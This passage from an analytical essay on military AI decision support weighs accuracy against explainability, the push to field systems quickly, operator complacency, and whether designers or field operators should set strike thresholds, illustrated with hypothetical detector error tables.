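*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) reports the main moral argument for capable systems, that they promise more accurate operations and better compliance with the laws of war. If this is true, declining the better system also harms people, although nobody will ever know who they are. If the corps's staff checked no labels, keeping the older launcher detector would add 30 mistakes in every 1,000 images.

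The ethicist Alex London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They have also sometimes been wrong when they had a good explanation. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because a plausible theory predicted that this would prevent the disease from returning, and clinical trials later proved the theory false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". He concludes that where causes are poorly understood, doctors should care more about whether a tool has been shown to work than about whether its workings can be explained.

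One of his examples is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as less likely to die than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network predicted accurately for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care.

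An army could make the same mistake. Suppose a model rates a mountain road as safe because every convoy on it has had an armed escort, and a staff officer then withdraws the escort because of that rating. London would prevent this by testing the model for the exact decision it will inform. That would work if someone thinks to test the model on convoys without an escort, and reading the model might give them the idea.

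The comparison with medicine has two other weaknesses. London wants developers to compare a tool with existing practice in trials that measure what happens to patients, and an army can run similar trials for launcher detection but not for war plans. An enemy can also disguise its forces in response to a new detection tool, which a tumour does not do when hospitals buy a new scanner.

London's argument is also largely compatible with preferring predictability, because he objects to the demand for explanations, which Wood questions too. He would restrict each tool to the tasks for which it has been validated and have developers identify the conditions in which it becomes inaccurate. A detector tested this way would still be opaque, but its users would know a great deal about when to doubt it. A 2025 review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial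 Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but does not extend it to every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

### If an opponent does not wait

The Department of War strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It requires the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks". This reasoning deserves to be taken seriously because if an opponent's software finds a launcher in a minute and yours needs an hour, your soldiers may die while your staff is checking a label.

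Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how fast technology spreads, not by whether it works. This is slightly unfair, because the strategy also requires metrics for the effect on missions. The Belfer Center debate raised a deeper problem, which is that a lead in technology does not automatically become a military advantage. An opponent who fields an unreliable targeting system early may waste missiles on decoys, and a force gains nothing by rushing to field a similar system.

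The 30-day rule also makes one kind of predictability harder to obtain. A detector might need 2,400 test cases, which would mean running 80 a day for a month. That is feasible for images whose correct labels are known, but much less feasible for a general-purpose language model, and the officers using it would have to relearn its weaknesses after each update. The argument from competition is strongest for tasks that testers can score quickly, because a force can then adopt new models quickly and still have evidence of how they perform.

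### Is a nearly perfect system the most dangerous?

Zerilli and colleagues argue that as a machine becomes more reliable, its supervisor finds it harder to stay alert for the occasional failure and so loses control of it. They call this the control problem, and report that it affects experts as much as novices and that training does little to prevent it. They conclude that high-stakes decisions should not depend on such a system unless it is significantly better than a human. People still stop watching a system that good, but it makes few errors for them to miss.

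A better system lets *more* errors through only if people's attention declines faster than the system's error rate. The table uses invented figures to show when this happens.

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Share that people catch | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 20 |
| 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 50, with people kept alert | 80% | 10 |
| 10 | None | 10 |

The second system gives a quarter as many wrong answers as the first. The staff end up worse off only because the share of these they miss rises more than fourfold, from 10 to 60 per cent. A more accurate system can therefore lead to worse results, but only if attention falls steeply, and a force would have to measure that fall before giving up the better system.

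The third row matters most for the choice. With alert staff, the better system lets through half as many errors as the weaker one and gives the staff far fewer to find. Zerilli's argument favours improving oversight if a force can keep its staff alert, but otherwise the weaker system may be safer.

The evidence on keeping people alert is limited. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy. Zerilli and colleagues also think "catch trials", in which organisers plant errors for the staff to find, look promising but need more research. A headquarters that planted false nominations that could never reach a weapon would also learn which row of the table describes it. Adding a second supervisor may not help, because people who share a task tend to put in less effort.

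Zerilli and colleagues have more confidence in dividing the work between people and machines. The machine would handle the parts it does better, and people would have demanding work of their own instead of watching a screen. They cite New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, which processes about two million claims a year and accepts about 96 per cent of them. Its algorithm can accept a simple claim but cannot decline one, and every doubtful case goes to a person. The software therefore cannot wrongly decline a claim, which is the mistake that would hurt a claimant most.

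A military version might be allowed to remove objects from a target list but never to add them. It could not cause a wrongful strike, but it could remove a real launcher from the list, so whether the design is safe depends on which error the force fears more. The best-studied cases of operators growing careless come from cockpits, cars and control rooms, where nothing happens for long periods. A Patriot crew works in much the same conditions, but an analyst working through 100 nominations an hour does not, and may grow careless for different reasons or not at all.

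### Should designers decide instead of operators?

People are opaque too, and they make terrible mistakes without AI. Axelrod (2023), in *Reducing Human and AI Risk in Autonomous Systems*, recounts the series of human errors behind the 2021 Kabul drone strike. London notes that the reasons people give for their decisions may be rationalisations made after the fact. One argument for human judgement is that officers have a lifetime's experience of how tired or frightened people fail, and can question a colleague. This is a reason to think human errors are easier to foresee, but it does not show that humans make fewer of them.

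Santoro, a professor of management, cites human weakness to challenge the idea that high stakes call for a person to approve each strike. In his example, soldiers see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. It may carry explosives or a family. The soldiers are tired and under pressure, and they have to judge from the van's movements, its timing and how far it departs from local habits. Santoro thinks their last-minute override is least reliable in these conditions.

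He wants commanders and designers to decide in advance how to balance missed threats against wrongful strikes. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in its pattern of engagements, instead of second-guessing each decision. He answers the objection that combat is too varied for any model by arguing that novelty is a problem for people too, and he asks why one exhausted person would do better in a situation that defeats a model trained on extensive data.

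In an unfamiliar case, the person and the model may both do badly, and the right choice may then be to hold fire. Or the person may do badly but still do better than the model. The evidence is mixed. Maven, trained mostly on desert data, was reportedly less accurate than human analysts in 2024, whereas the best software in the DASH 3 trial far outperformed people on unfamiliar problems. But the company had prepared its software's data in advance, so the problems were much less new to the software than to the people. The comparison depends on how new the case is to each, and a force can find out which does better only by testing both on the same unfamiliar cases.

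Santoro also argues that if cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, a model can in principle learn them. But someone must first have recorded those cues, and a soldier can know that the baker drives a white van without any record of it. Santoro's objection does not apply to that soldier, because it concerns people who override a system under extreme time pressure with no more information than the system has.

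Another difficulty for designers is that the right moment to strike depends on local facts as well as values. If commanders decide that a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed threat, a strike is justified only if the van is more than 90 per cent likely to be hostile. Suppose also that hostile vans move in a certain pattern 90 per cent of the time and innocent ones 5 per cent of the time.

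| Share of white vans that are hostile | Chance that a van with this pattern is hostile | Strike? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | Yes |
| 1 in 20 | 49% | No |

A fixed rule to strike whenever this pattern appears would be right in the first town and badly wrong in the second. Officials in a capital can set the nine-to-one ratio months ahead, but someone in the field has to supply the share of vans that are hostile and keep it up to date. Patriot's worldwide missile criteria had a defect similar to that of the fixed rule.

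Santoro's monitors might notice such a problem, but Zerilli and colleagues think people are worst at watching a mostly reliable system for rare failures. Santoro expects technology to help the monitors but doesn't describe it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) takes the opposite position on policy and calls for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal engagements. This would ensure that a person is present, but they would still need time and independent evidence to be useful. Even so, Santoro is persuasive that operators should not each choose their own balance between the two errors. If they did, whether a van survives would depend on who is on duty.

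### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and others would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. In this example, two hypothetical detectors examine the same 1,000 objects.

| | Launchers missed | Civilian vehicles marked as launchers | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious detector | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Aggressive detector | 10 | 10 | 20 |

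The aggressive detector is more accurate. It finds 20 more launchers but wrongly marks five more civilian vehicles, so if staff act on every label, the cautious one is preferable whenever a wrongful strike is more than four times as bad as a missed launcher. Two officers could accept every number in the table and still choose differently because they weigh lives and dangers differently, and more testing would not settle that. How bad a wrongful strike is relative to a missed launcher also depends on the circumstances, since missing a launcher aimed at a city is worse than missing one aimed at an empty runway.

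Some people would refuse to set a ratio. Simpson, writing about autonomous weapons, holds that a force may not make its own soldiers safer by putting civilians at greater risk, and that the weapons must endanger civilians less than a force without them would. If the same limit applied to decision support, and a staff without software would wrongly mark eight vehicles, the cautious detector would be acceptable and the aggressive one would not, however many soldiers it saved. The law of war is more permissive because it lets a commander weigh some of these harms against each other.

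By contrast, a force can test whether analysts stop checking a reliable detector, and whether people or software cope better with unfamiliar cases. It can also measure how many civilian vehicles each detector marks, at least under the conditions it tests. Whether an opponent will gain from fielding AI first is also a factual question, but there may be no good evidence on it until a war has begun.
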